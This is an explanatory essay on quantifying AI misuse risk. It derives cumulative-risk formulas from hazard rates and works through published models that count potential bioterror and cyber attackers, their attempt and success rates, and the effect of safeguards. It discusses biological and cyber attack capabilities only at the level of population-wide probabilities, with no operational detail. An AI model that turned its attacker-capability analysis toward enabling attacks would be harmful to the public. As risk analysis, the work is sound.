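# Estimating cumulative AI misuse risk from yearly attack rates and the spread of dangerous capabilities

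## How a yearly probability becomes a risk over many years

Cumulative risk models of AI misuse estimate how likely it is that somebody will use AI to help carry out at least one catastrophic attack during a stated period. The attack may be biological, such as the release of an engineered virus, or digital. Analysts usually start with a yearly probability and use it to calculate the risk over five, ten or twenty-five years. But the yearly probability changes over that time, because AI can make attacks that once took rare skill possible for many more people, and defences may come late.

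The analyst needs an exact description of the event that counts, its yearly rate with and without the new capability, an estimate of how quickly the capability spreads, a date and strength for the defences, and a time window, meaning the start and end of the period over which the risk adds up. Nobody can measure most of these inputs the way an engineer measures a pump's failure rate, but the arithmetic that combines them is old and settled. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency, traces it to nineteenth-century insurers who had to set profitable premiums for ships and lives. Disputes about a final figure should therefore be about the inputs.

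### From one year to many

Suppose that the probability of an attack in any one year is p, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through that year without an attack is 1 − p. Getting through T years means getting through every one of them, and the chances multiply: (1 − p) × (1 − p) and so on, T times over. What is left is the probability of at least one attack:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^T

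Multiplying the yearly probability p by the number of years T gives a close approximation of the cumulative risk when the product is small. At 10% a year, however, it gives 100% after ten years and 110% after eleven, while the formula 1 − (1 − p)^T gives 65% and 69%.

In *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate*, a NASA teaching note, Adams (2017) uses the example of land in a "100-year floodplain". If the chance of a flood is one in a hundred each year, the chance of at least one flood in ten years is 9.6%. Adams also calculates the ten-year chance using a continuous rate of one flood per hundred years, which gives 9.5%. The results are close, but a rate, unlike a probability, can exceed 1, because an event can happen more than once a year.

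When conditions change, the hazard rate is a more useful starting point than the yearly probability. The hazard rate is the rate per year at which an event occurs, given current conditions and that the event has not happened yet. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, which may be 45 miles an hour at one instant and different the next. *Survival Models*, a set of Princeton lecture notes by Rodríguez, formally defines it as the probability that the event happens in a short interval, given that it has not happened before, divided by the length of the interval, in the limit as that length approaches zero. For small values, the hazard rate and the yearly probability are almost equal. A hazard rate of 1.5% a year means a probability of 1.49% over one year.

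Dividing a year into shorter and shorter periods shows how a hazard rate translates into a risk. At a deliberately large rate of 0.5 a year, treating the year as a single period gives a 0.5 chance of no event. Two half-years, each with a 0.25 chance of an event, give 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.563. Twelve months give 0.600, and 365 days give 0.606. As the periods get shorter, the chance approaches 0.6065, which is e^(−0.5), where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. At any constant hazard rate λ, the chance of T years without an event is e^(−λT).

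If the rate varies, every slice has its own. Multiplying powers of e amounts to adding their exponents, so all one needs is the total of each rate times the length of time for which it held. That total is the cumulative hazard, which Rodríguez glosses as "the sum of the risks you face". Mathematicians write the sum over ever finer slices as ∫λ(t) dt, the area under the curve of the hazard rate, and the general formula is

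cumulative risk = 1 − exp(−∫λ(t) dt)

where exp(x) is another way of writing e^x. Five years at 0.3% followed by five years at 1.5% make a cumulative hazard of 0.015 + 0.075 = 0.09, and so a cumulative risk of 8.6%. Putting the dangerous years first leaves the ten-year figure unchanged, although the risk over the first five years rises from 1.5% to 7.2%.

The same formula works with months. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which models loss of human control over AI rather than misuse, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. The formula can also convert a probability into a cumulative hazard, and Gan converts a 75% probability of catastrophe into a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

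Many forecasts give the total probability of an event by a certain date, so yearly risks often have to be calculated from those totals. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, does this with results from a large forecasting tournament. The tournament's subject experts gave a median probability of 1.22% that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by the end of 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. Under the formula, those figures imply a hazard rate of about 0.36% a year between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.05% a year for the following half-century. A single average rate for the century would hide this drop. The drop may reflect real foresight about defences, but it may also be an artefact, since the figures are medians of answers to three separate questions and perhaps no single expert would forecast that path.

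### Which figure to report

If events can repeat, and one event does not alter the rate of the next, cumulative hazard is also the expected number of events in the window. NIST uses separate terms for the two cases. "Hazard rate" applies only to the first failure of things that nobody repairs, while a system that fails, gets repaired and fails again has a "rate of occurrence of failures". For rare events, the expected number is almost equal to the probability of at least one event. A cumulative hazard of 0.03 means 0.03 expected events and a 2.96% chance of at least one. A cumulative hazard of 0.375 means 0.375 expected events but only a 31.3% chance of at least one, because the expected number also counts repeat events. The probability of two or more events is about 5.5%.

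For frequent attacks, such as those in cyber misuse, the figure to report is the expected number of successes rather than the probability of at least one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates that ransomware criminals each make roughly 35 attempts a year, of which about a tenth succeed. At that rate, a ten-person gang would make 350 attempts a year and succeed in about 35. The probability of at least one success would be within one part in a quadrillion of certainty. If AI doubled the gang's output, that probability would barely change, but the expected number of successes would rise from 35 to 70.

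Expected deaths depend on the severity of each event as well as its probability. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates both the yearly probability of, and expected deaths from, epidemics that a lone attacker or a very small group might start. If AI systems reached certain levels of skill in laboratory coaching and operational planning, and nobody added safeguards, the yearly probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, a figure that can be compared with the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework, as a probability alone could not. But expected deaths are much less certain than the probability, because Righetti's range for deaths in a single epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million, and this hundredfold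 uncertainty adds to any uncertainty about the rate.

Cumulative risk suits decisions that depend on whether an attack happens at all. For example, a society may have to decide whether to tolerate a one-in-ten chance of an attack within a decade, or a first attack might change the world so much that counting a second makes little sense. Expected deaths or losses are better for weighing the cost of a safeguard against the harm it prevents, provided that the analyst shows the severity assumption separately, because readers otherwise cannot tell a likely small disaster from an unlikely enormous one.

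### A running example

This example uses one set of illustrative numbers to show how much each modelling choice matters. The event is a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The baseline hazard, meaning the hazard rate without the new AI capability, is 0.3% a year. The added hazard, meaning the extra hazard rate once the capability has spread fully and no new defence exists, is 1.2% a year, which brings the total to 1.5%. The 0.3% and 1.5% figures are median expert answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Defence effectiveness, meaning the share of the added hazard that a fully adopted defence removes, is 90%.

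With the rate held constant, first at the baseline and then at the full 1.5%, the formula gives the following.

| Time window | Cumulative hazard at 0.3% a year | Cumulative risk at 0.3% a year | Cumulative hazard at 1.5% a year | Cumulative risk at 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.015 | 1.5% | 0.075 | 7.2% |
| 10 years | 0.030 | 3.0% | 0.150 | 13.9% |
| 25 years | 0.075 | 7.2% | 0.375 | 31.3% |

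These figures use 0.3% and 1.5% as hazard rates. Treating them as yearly probabilities and using 1 − (1 − p)^T gives 31.5% in the bottom right corner, a negligible discrepancy compared with the others. The 7.2% appears twice because twenty-five years at the low rate and five years at the high rate give the same cumulative hazard. A 7.2% risk reported without its time window could therefore come from either rate, even though one is five times the other.

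The table also shows that the ten-year risk stays between 3.0% and 13.9% as long as the hazard rate stays between 0.3% and 1.5%. Assumptions about the spread of the capability and the timing of defences only affect where in that range the risk falls.

The table does not account for severity. At 1.5% a year, the expected number of epidemics over ten years is 0.15. Each epidemic by definition kills more than 100,000 people, so expected deaths are more than 15,000. If the average epidemic killed 2.5 million people, which is Righetti's central figure, expected deaths would be 375,000, but the cumulative risk would still be 13.9%.

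### Where the approach came from

The idea of giving many people a small yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and then combining those chances, came into this field from work on the Fermi paradox, the question of why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, Cooper (2013) proposed that any species capable of space travel will soon also understand its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone. Cooper gave every member of a large population a small yearly chance of releasing such a pathogen. With enough people, a release becomes nearly certain even if each person's chance is negligible.

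Sotos (2019), *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, reduces this to two parameters. E is the number of entities, in practice people, able to end a civilization, and P is the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the civilization survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(E × y). Setting this probability to one half and solving for y gives a median survival time of about 0.7/(E × P), where 0.7 is the natural logarithm of 2, rounded up, and ln(1 − P) is approximated as −P. According to a later paper, Sotos (2021), *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, the error in that approximation is about 5% when P is 0.1 and shrinks quickly as P falls, so it is negligible for the tiny values of P considered here.

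To estimate E, the number of people with the relevant skill, Sotos used the roughly 180,000 people who had published five or more papers on genetic techniques in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. Nobody has comparable data for P. If each of those 180,000 people had a one in ten million chance per year of ending civilization, the median survival time would be about 39 years, or about 385 years if the chance were one in a hundred million. Sotos also estimates survival times of decades to centuries, even with optimistic values for human behaviour. In the model, the number of surviving civilizations halves with each median lifetime, so only about one in 10^24 is left after eighty median lifetimes. Sotos uses this to explain why we see no sign of other civilizations.

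I would not want to rest much on these lifetimes, might be the reader's reaction, and it would be a fair one.

P is a guess, and a publication record is at best a rough sign of the ability to build a pathogen. The structure has lasted better than the numbers. It separates how many people could build a pathogen from how likely each of them is to do it, and it can account for differences between people. As *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* points out, three people with six times the ordinary yearly probability count as eighteen ordinary people.

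### Letting the rate change

Sotos also let E grow and found that growth of 1% a year cuts the median survival time by about two thirds, from 600 years to about 190. A short calculation gives a similar result. A 600-year median implies an initial hazard rate of about 0.12% a year. If that rate grows with E at a continuous 1% a year, the probability of survival falls to one half after about 195 years, when E is about seven times its starting value.

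A constant rate ignores these changes. Rodríguez notes that the constant-hazard case is probably too simple to be useful in applications by itself, and AI misuse is harder to model than most applications. The number of capable people can jump within months of a new model's release. Defences can lower the rate again, which neither a fixed E × P nor a steadily growing one allows for. Attackers may copy one another, so that attacks come in clusters, and P may vary or be poorly known.

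The model for the rest of the running example keeps the general formula and lets the hazard rate move:

λ(t) = baseline + added × access(t) × (1 − effectiveness × defence(t))

Here access(t), the access curve, is how far the capability has spread among potential attackers at date t, as a share of its final reach. Defence(t) is the share of the matching defence in place at that date. Both range from 0 to 1. Before the capability spreads, access is 0 and the hazard rate is the baseline 0.3%. With full access and no defence, the rate is 1.5%. With full access and a fully adopted defence, 10% of the added 1.2 percentage points remains. The remaining 0.12 points are the residual hazard, which brings the rate to 0.42%.

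The simplest access curve is a sudden step. Clancy assumes something close to this, with a discrete jump in the yearly risk of biological catastrophe once science reaches a certain point. Suppose, in the running example, that the capability arrives all at once after two years and the defence does the same three years later. A ten-year window then contains two years at 0.3%, three at 1.5% and five at 0.42%. The cumulative hazard is 0.006 + 0.045 + 0.021 = 0.072, and the cumulative risk is 6.9%, about half the 13.9% from the constant high rate. The three undefended years account for more than 60% of the cumulative hazard.

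The equation assumes a constant baseline, although biotechnology may become cheaper and easier without AI. It also assumes that the defence reduces only the added hazard. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, would presumably also stop some attackers who never used AI, and to that extent the equation overstates the risk. Finally, the equation adds up risk only over time. Gan also includes a "step hazard", which builds up with each gain in capability however long the gain takes. That makes sense for a system that might escape control during its training, but leaving it out seems reasonable for misuse, which requires a person with time to act.

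## Estimating the yearly rate by counting people who could attack

Sotos multiplied a number of people by a single yearly probability that any one of them would end civilization. Models of AI misuse keep that structure, but they sort the people into types and split the probability in two. For each type of attacker, the analyst multiplies the number of people who could carry out the attack by the attempt rate, which is the probability per capable person per year of trying, and then by the chance that an attempt ends in the event. Adding up the types gives the hazard rate:

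hazard rate = sum over types of (capable people × attempt rate × chance of success)

The method is attractive because researchers can measure some of these factors, even though no trial can directly measure the yearly probability of a catastrophe. For example, universities publish how many biology doctorates they award, and a laboratory trial can measure how much an AI system helps beginners.

### Deciding what counts as the event

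The analyst can estimate the factors only after defining who attacks, with what, and how much harm counts. Righetti considers attacks by one to five people who take no direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. To count, the attackers must cause an epidemic with a transmissible virus they made themselves, and the epidemic must kill more than 10,000 people within three years. The 2009 swine flu killed enough people to meet that threshold, but the 2001 anthrax letters did not. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway, falls outside the definition because more than five of its members worked on weapons.

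The running example counts events with any human cause, including states, larger groups and accidents, so its rate should be higher than Righetti's. Its threshold of 100,000 deaths lowers the rate, but only slightly. Righetti's 90% range for deaths in an epidemic starts at 100,000, so only about one in twenty of the epidemics in the model would be too small to count.

Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI, since it counts only lone attackers and very small groups. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who argue that the field's focus on the "lone wolf" leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". To estimate a rate for all attackers, an analyst has to add the other types to the sum, each with its own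 count and attempt rate.

### Righetti's count, step by step

Righetti divides potential attackers into people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else, counting only those who could afford the equipment. To count the biology doctorates, Righetti starts with the roughly 2,600 that US universities award each year, multiplies by 16 to cover earlier cohorts, and keeps the 60% with enough money. Multiplying by 3.5 to extend the US figure to the world gives about 87,000, which Righetti raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates. Sotos's figure is close, at 180,000, so the estimate of biology doctorates looks fairly reliable.

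Laboratory success is the share of each group who could make a known virus under good conditions. The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly about this share. Some thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their specialty, while others thought most beginners could manage with online help. An earlier panel of twelve experts estimated 55–75% for highly skilled people and 0–5% for novices, while a larger survey implied about 11% for people with doctorates and 1% for science graduates. Righetti settles on 20% for the more skilled group and 1% for the less skilled.

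These figures depend on how long people keep trying. Righetti defines an attempt as at least a month of work, and estimates that about 16% of people who make one would still be working after six months. In the survey, people who kept going for at least six months accounted for 85% of the science graduates' overall chance of success. The attempt rate and the success rate therefore need to use the same definition of an attempt. Combining the number of people who try for a month with the success rate of people who try for a year would greatly overstate the risk.

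Operational success is the share who would also get past obstacles outside the laboratory, such as suppliers' checks and the police. Multiplying this by the share who succeed in the laboratory is correct only if operational success is estimated for people who have already succeeded there. People who can do difficult laboratory work are probably more capable than the average would-be terrorist in other ways too, so the average success rate would be too low. Righetti makes a rough upward adjustment for this instead of modelling the correlation.

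In the AI scenario, a system has crossed two thresholds. In a controlled trial, it raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus within three months. It also helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. Righetti assumes people with doctorates benefit too, and that more people try once success looks more likely. The operational success rate stays the same because the AI's help with planning roughly offsets the lower average ability of the newly capable people.

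The table gives Righetti's rounded inputs, and an arrow marks each one that changes in the AI scenario. The rows for capable people and successful releases are calculated by multiplying those inputs.

| | Biology doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
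| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable people | 20,000 → 40,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Attempt rate, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Successful releases a year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

Righetti's summary tables mislabel the operational row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the body of the work derives the same numbers as success rates.

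Righetti gives each release a 20% chance of "taking off", meaning that it causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The releases in the table add up to 0.0081 a year without the AI system and 0.0568 with it. Multiplying each total by 20% gives yearly rates of 0.16% and 1.14% for epidemics of that size.

Righetti's results come from a simulation that draws each input at random from its range, many thousands of times. The medians are the 0.15% and 1.0% a year given earlier (1.05% before rounding), with 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% and 0.15% to 13%. In the simulation, the number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000, whereas the rounded inputs give 124,000 and 1.13 million. The figures differ because most of the ranges are lopsided, with a long tail of high values, and the median of a sum or product of such quantities generally differs from what their central values would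 give.

The gap is wider for deaths. Multiplying Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic by 0.15% gives 3,750 deaths a year, nearly twice the simulated median of 2,000. For a model like this one, a hand calculation within a factor of two of the published figure is reasonable confirmation, while a larger gap suggests a mistake.

### Why eleven times the people means seven times the risk

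In Righetti's simulation, the number of capable people grows about elevenfold, but the yearly rate grows only about sevenfold because most of the newly capable people don't have doctorates, and Righetti thinks they are much less likely to try. People with doctorates make up about 16% of the capable people in the table without the AI system and less than 4% with it. Their share of successful releases falls from 74% to 21%.

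The rise would be even smaller if Righetti had not also doubled the attempt rates of the other two groups. With the old attempt rates and the new success rates, the table gives a yearly rate of 0.69%, about four times the starting figure. So nearly half of the increase comes from an assumption about motivation, although the thresholds that define the scenario concern only what people can do. The assumption is plausible, but testing an AI system's biological skill could not confirm it.

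At a constant yearly rate, Righetti's medians give a ten-year cumulative risk of 1.5% without the AI system and 10.0% with it. The corresponding figures in the running example are 3.0% and 13.9%. The added hazard is 0.9 percentage points a year in Righetti's model and 1.2 in the running example. These are close, given how much the two events differ.

Righetti gets the 20% chance that the virus starts an epidemic by multiplying a 40% chance that any known virus design could start one today, a 50% chance that the attacker picks a suitable design, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The result is 16%, which he rounds up. But a suitable design either exists for every attacker or for none, and if none exists, every attack would fail. At 1.05% a year for 25 years, the usual formula, which treats each year as independent, gives a cumulative risk of 23%. Treating the 40% as a single unknown that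 holds for the whole period gives about 19%.

### The attempt rate is the weakest input

Righetti calls the attempt rate the "radicalization rate" and estimates it in several ways. In about thirty years, two cases seem to have involved science graduates who might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one, which suggests about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Plots to assassinate US presidents, which are better recorded, occur at a little under 0.1 per million. Multiplying the number of people with extreme beliefs by the share of extremists who turn violent gives figures as low as 0.00002, and some answers in the forecasting survey were as high as 100. Righetti treats these last two figures, which differ by a factor of five million, as outer bounds and chooses 0.03 for science graduates, with a range of 0.003 to 0.3.

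One way to check the chosen rates is to compare the number of attempts they imply with the number on record. If the rates hold for everyone in each group, including the great majority who would fail, the world should see about 2.6 attempts a year, three quarters of them by people with neither a doctorate nor a science degree. A public database lists only 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents of any kind between 1993 and 2024, or one every two and a half years. The rates may be too high, or the records may be incomplete, because police do not publish every plot they stop and people who give up go unnoticed. For ricin, a plant poison, public sources show about one US incident every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

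Even with better records, the attempt rate would be uncertain because motives change. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and one widely reported attack can inspire others. People may also be more willing to attempt an attack when they expect it to work. Someone who thinks a weapon would take a year and probably fail has less reason to start than someone who expects a one in five chance of success after three months. An AI system that improves the odds could therefore raise the attempt rate as well as the success rate.

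In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the laboratory success rate of science graduates rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

Researchers can study how often people succeed at laboratory work by giving volunteers harmless tasks, but they cannot observe how many people would attempt mass murder if it became easier. Righetti suggests that government agencies with private information may be able to estimate that number more precisely.

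### What the reviewers thought

Righetti paid six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting, to estimate every input. They could then give a different answer from the model's if they thought it was wrong. Their median yearly rate was 0.1% without the AI system and 0.6% with it, and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. The experts as a separate group estimated that the number of capable people would grow from 75,000 to 350,000, less than half as fast as in Righetti's estimate, and that the yearly rate would rise from 0.2% to 0.6%.

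An increase of 0.5 percentage points is a little over half of Righetti's 0.9. At a constant rate of 0.6% a year, the ten-year risk is 5.8% instead of 10.0%.

The similarity provides only limited reassurance because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered, so their estimates are not independent of it. The medians also do not show that, on several inputs, one person's 90% range did not overlap with another's. Still, the exercise revealed some specific differences. For example, the superforecasters put the attempt rate of science graduates about three times higher than Righetti did.

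### A few strong attackers or many weak ones

Whether a headcount should focus on the many weak actors or the few powerful ones depends on how many steps an attacker must complete. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model an attack as a chain of independent steps. An actor's chance of success at each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. Power is distributed across actors according to a power law, so weak actors are common and strong ones very rare.

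Suppose that 1,000 weak actors each have a 30% chance of completing each step of an attack, one strong actor has a 95% chance, and all of them try. With ten steps, the expected number of successes is 0.006 for all the weak actors together and 0.60 for the strong one, so the strong actor is about a hundred times as likely to be responsible for an attack. If the number of steps falls to six while everyone's skill and hostility stay the same, the two sides are almost exactly level. With five steps, the weak actors are three times as likely to be responsible.

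Sandberg and Nelson reach the same conclusion more generally. If an attack happens, the perpetrator is most likely a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps in an attack falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly determines who can succeed. Righetti's table shows the same shift toward weaker actors, with most of the risk moving from people with doctorates to everyone else when the AI system makes laboratory work easier.

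Montague, in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that finding out whether a new organism will spread in the real world is so much harder than the other steps that AI help with those hardly matters. Spread depends mostly on the surroundings, such as human bodies and behaviour, so nobody can calculate it from the organism's design, and even an extremely intelligent AI system would lack the necessary data. Montague estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times as hard as the earlier ones, and concludes that only well-resourced actors who intend harm could create an organism that spreads. On this view, governments should look for large secret programmes instead of restricting many small users of biotechnology.

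Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, whom he reads as saying that weak actors make up most of the danger. In their abstract, they say this only for short chains, and their point about the hardest step already allows for his argument. His actual disagreement is with Righetti, and much of it arises because they consider different events. Montague considers new organisms that could cause a global catastrophe, and expects that doctors and officials would recognise a known disease and respond quickly. Righetti counts known viruses and uses a threshold of 10,000 deaths, which an outbreak could pass long before it threatened the whole world.

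The factual part of the disagreement belongs in the take-off probability. An analyst who accepts Montague's view for Righetti's event as well might lower that probability from 20% to 0.2%, and the yearly rate with the AI system would fall from about 1% to 0.01%. Montague's reasoning about why spread is hard to predict seems sound to me, but his multipliers are judgements rather than measurements, and an attacker may gamble on an untested design.

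### Counting attackers in cyberspace

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) contains the closest cyber counterpart. A worm is malicious software that spreads between computers by itself. The event the paper considers is a worm that destroys or locks data on a large number of machines and does more than $1 billion of economic damage. The paper estimates that, in 2017, North Korea's WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and Russia's NotPetya about $10 billion. Both used attack code that had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

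Halstead and Righetti believe that the main thing less skilled attackers lack is an "elite exploit", their term for code that takes control of widely used software without any action by the victim. Their AI scenario assumes that a study finds that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers can develop one within three months with AI help.

They sort attackers into five classes. For each class, they estimate the probability that an attacker in it could build such a worm and the probability that at least one member would release a worm if able. They combine the classes with the formula 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅), where each p is the product of a class's two probabilities, and multiply the result by the damage. They count only the first large attack because it might lead to better defences or to imitation, either of which would change the rate of later attacks.

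The table gives the median answers for a world without further AI progress, in the order authors / cyber experts / superforecasters.

| Class of attacker | Estimated number | Able to develop an elite exploit within a year | At least one willing to release a worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | about 1 million | 0% / 0% / 0% | 99% / 90% / 99% |
| Lone professionals | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% | 85% / 85% / 99% |
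| Teams such as large criminal groups | 100–1,000 | 6% / 1% / 25% | 4% / 60% / 90% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 | 33% / 27% / 70% | 4% / 57% / 18% |
| The most capable states | about 5 | 95% / 94% / 95% | 3% / 35% / 5% |

The people most willing to release a worm are the least able to build one. The evidence for their willingness is that individuals regularly released worms before 2005, when software was easier to attack.

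Combining these medians with those for the remaining work of building a worm gives a yearly probability of roughly 4% for the authors, 26% for the superforecasters and 38% for the experts. The three groups largely agree on what the strongest states can do. The gap between the authors and the experts comes almost entirely from how willing they think states are, while much of the gap between the authors and the superforecasters comes from criminal groups and second-tier states. Only four experts answered this round, so the 38% is tentative.

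A weakness of the willingness question is that its answer is the probability that at least one member of a class would attack, which cannot exceed 100% however many would-be attackers there are. Suppose that 25% of lone professionals can develop an elite exploit and 8% of those can do the rest, so 2% can do everything. Multiplying by 85% willingness gives 1.7% a year. But if there are 50 willing professionals, each with an independent 2% chance of being able to succeed, the probability that at least one can is about 64%. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, a separate input for the number of actors might have been better, and Righetti's biological model includes one.

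In the model, the AI scenario adds roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from a first attack. Survey respondents also estimated the overall risk directly, and their median probability of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled under the AI scenario. These answers assume that developers release the AI system without safeguards as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

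The sample was small, with 21 people in the first round and 17 in the second. Unlike Righetti's reviewers, participants saw background material without the authors' estimates, which reduced the risk of anchoring but made it harder to find out why people disagreed. The median expert expected AI to reach the threshold in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but both groups answered before Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed a large improvement in writing exploits. Halstead and Righetti now call those dates conservative, and find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would already meet the threshold.

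### Is multiplying guesses better than guessing the answer?

A sceptic could fairly object that if experts have to guess the attempt rate anyway, they could guess the yearly risk directly instead of multiplying estimates, and they might do it better. An expert estimating the total can allow for things the formula leaves out, such as attackers rushing to copy a profitable method or companies spending more on security once losses mount. The formula usually treats its inputs as independent, and it may combine narrow estimates that experts all accept in a way that most experts would reject. They would then disagree about the structure of the model, which the analyst chose, rather than about its inputs.

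I think this objection is largely right about accuracy. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that breaking a question into parts sometimes improves estimates, but also that simple models generally do as well as complicated ones or better, especially when data are sparse. If the attempt rate has a hundredfold range, multiplying by it will give an imprecise estimate even when the count of biology graduates is careful.

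The method is useful because other people can check it. Two experts who give yearly risks of 0.1% and 1% may disagree about motives or laboratory skill, or may be picturing different attacks, and readers can tell which only if the experts give their inputs separately. Separate inputs also let readers calculate how a new finding would change the estimate, which they can't do with a guessed total. If a trial found that AI help raised the success of science graduates by three percentage points instead of ten, the yearly rate from the rounded inputs in Righetti's table would fall from 1.14% to 0.70%, with everything else unchanged.

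Nuclear engineers had a similar argument in the 1970s. Critics attacked the probabilities in the first large US study of reactor accidents, published in 1975, and the regulator later rejected some of its findings. But the study had traced much of the risk to seemingly minor failures rather than the dramatic ones regulators had concentrated on, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island followed that pattern. The comparison makes misuse models look somewhat better than they are, because reactor studies can draw on failure records for parts such as pumps and valves, while there is little comparable data on people who might attempt mass murder.

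Analysts can also collect both kinds of estimate and compare them. Several of Righetti's reviewers gave a final answer that differed from the product of their own inputs, although the two were close for the group as a whole. When a person's two estimates differ widely, the analyst can ask whether the person made an error or the formula left out something they consider important.

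## Estimating the yearly rate by asking forecasters

An analyst can ask forecasters for the yearly probability of the event instead of counting attackers. The forecasters answer once for current conditions and once assuming AI has reached a stated level of skill, and the difference is an estimate of the hazard AI adds. The analyst can then estimate defence effectiveness by asking again, assuming the same level of skill but with safeguards in place. The running example takes its rates from a study of this kind.

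### The question and the answers

For that study, published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then considered thirteen scenarios in which AI achieved particular test results by early 2026.

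The median expert answered 0.3% with no condition attached. The median answer rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

The superforecasters reacted much less to the same condition. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that their median in the study rose from 0.38% to 0.7%. With those answers, the added hazard in the running example would be 0.32 percentage points instead of 1.2, and the ten-year risk at the full rate would be 6.8% instead of 13.9%. But in the most severe scenario, where AI gave non-experts practical help at several stages, including making influenza virus, the superforecasters' median was 3%, above the experts' 2.3%. The superforecasters evidently did not think AI less dangerous in general than the experts did, but they may have seen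 a test score as weaker evidence than success in a laboratory.

The 0.3% also only approximates a baseline hazard, because participants were not asked to assume that AI lacked the skill. Suppose an expert sees a 10% chance that AI passes the test in time, and a 1.5% risk if it does. An overall answer of 0.3% then implies a risk of about 0.17% if AI fails. If the chance of passing were 20%, the implied risk if AI fails would be zero. Most experts expected AI to pass between 2030 and 2040, so they presumably gave it little chance of passing by early 2026, and the correction is probably small. Asking experts to estimate the risk without the capability would avoid the problem.

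### When the capability arrives early

The Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that in April 2025 it already matched the top team. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030.

O3's test result is not enough to conclude that the condition holds and the yearly risk is therefore 1.5%. Forecasters who expected such a result in the 2030s probably pictured the AI systems of that decade, with many other skills to match, and estimated the risk from those. If a less capable system passes the test early, the pass is weaker evidence of danger than they supposed. A later survey supports this. After o3's result, a panel of 77 forecasters still gave a median of 0.3% for a very similar event in 2028. The panels differed, so the comparison is loose, but the second panel clearly did not treat the test result as enough to raise the risk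 to 1.5%.

The early arrival should also lower confidence in the forecasts. Forecasters who are wrong by five years or more about when a capability will arrive may overestimate or underestimate its consequences too.

### Where the 90% comes from

The Institute also asked the experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the yearly risk was then 1.25%, and it fell to 0.4% when they also assumed two safeguards. The first was a requirement that developers of the most capable models keep the models' parameters private and guard against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions. The second was a requirement in major economies that sellers of synthetic DNA and similar products screen their customers and orders.

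Subtracting the 0.3% baseline gives an added hazard of 0.95 percentage points without the safeguards and 0.10 with them. The safeguards therefore remove 0.85 of the 0.95 points, or 89%, rounded to 90% in the running example.

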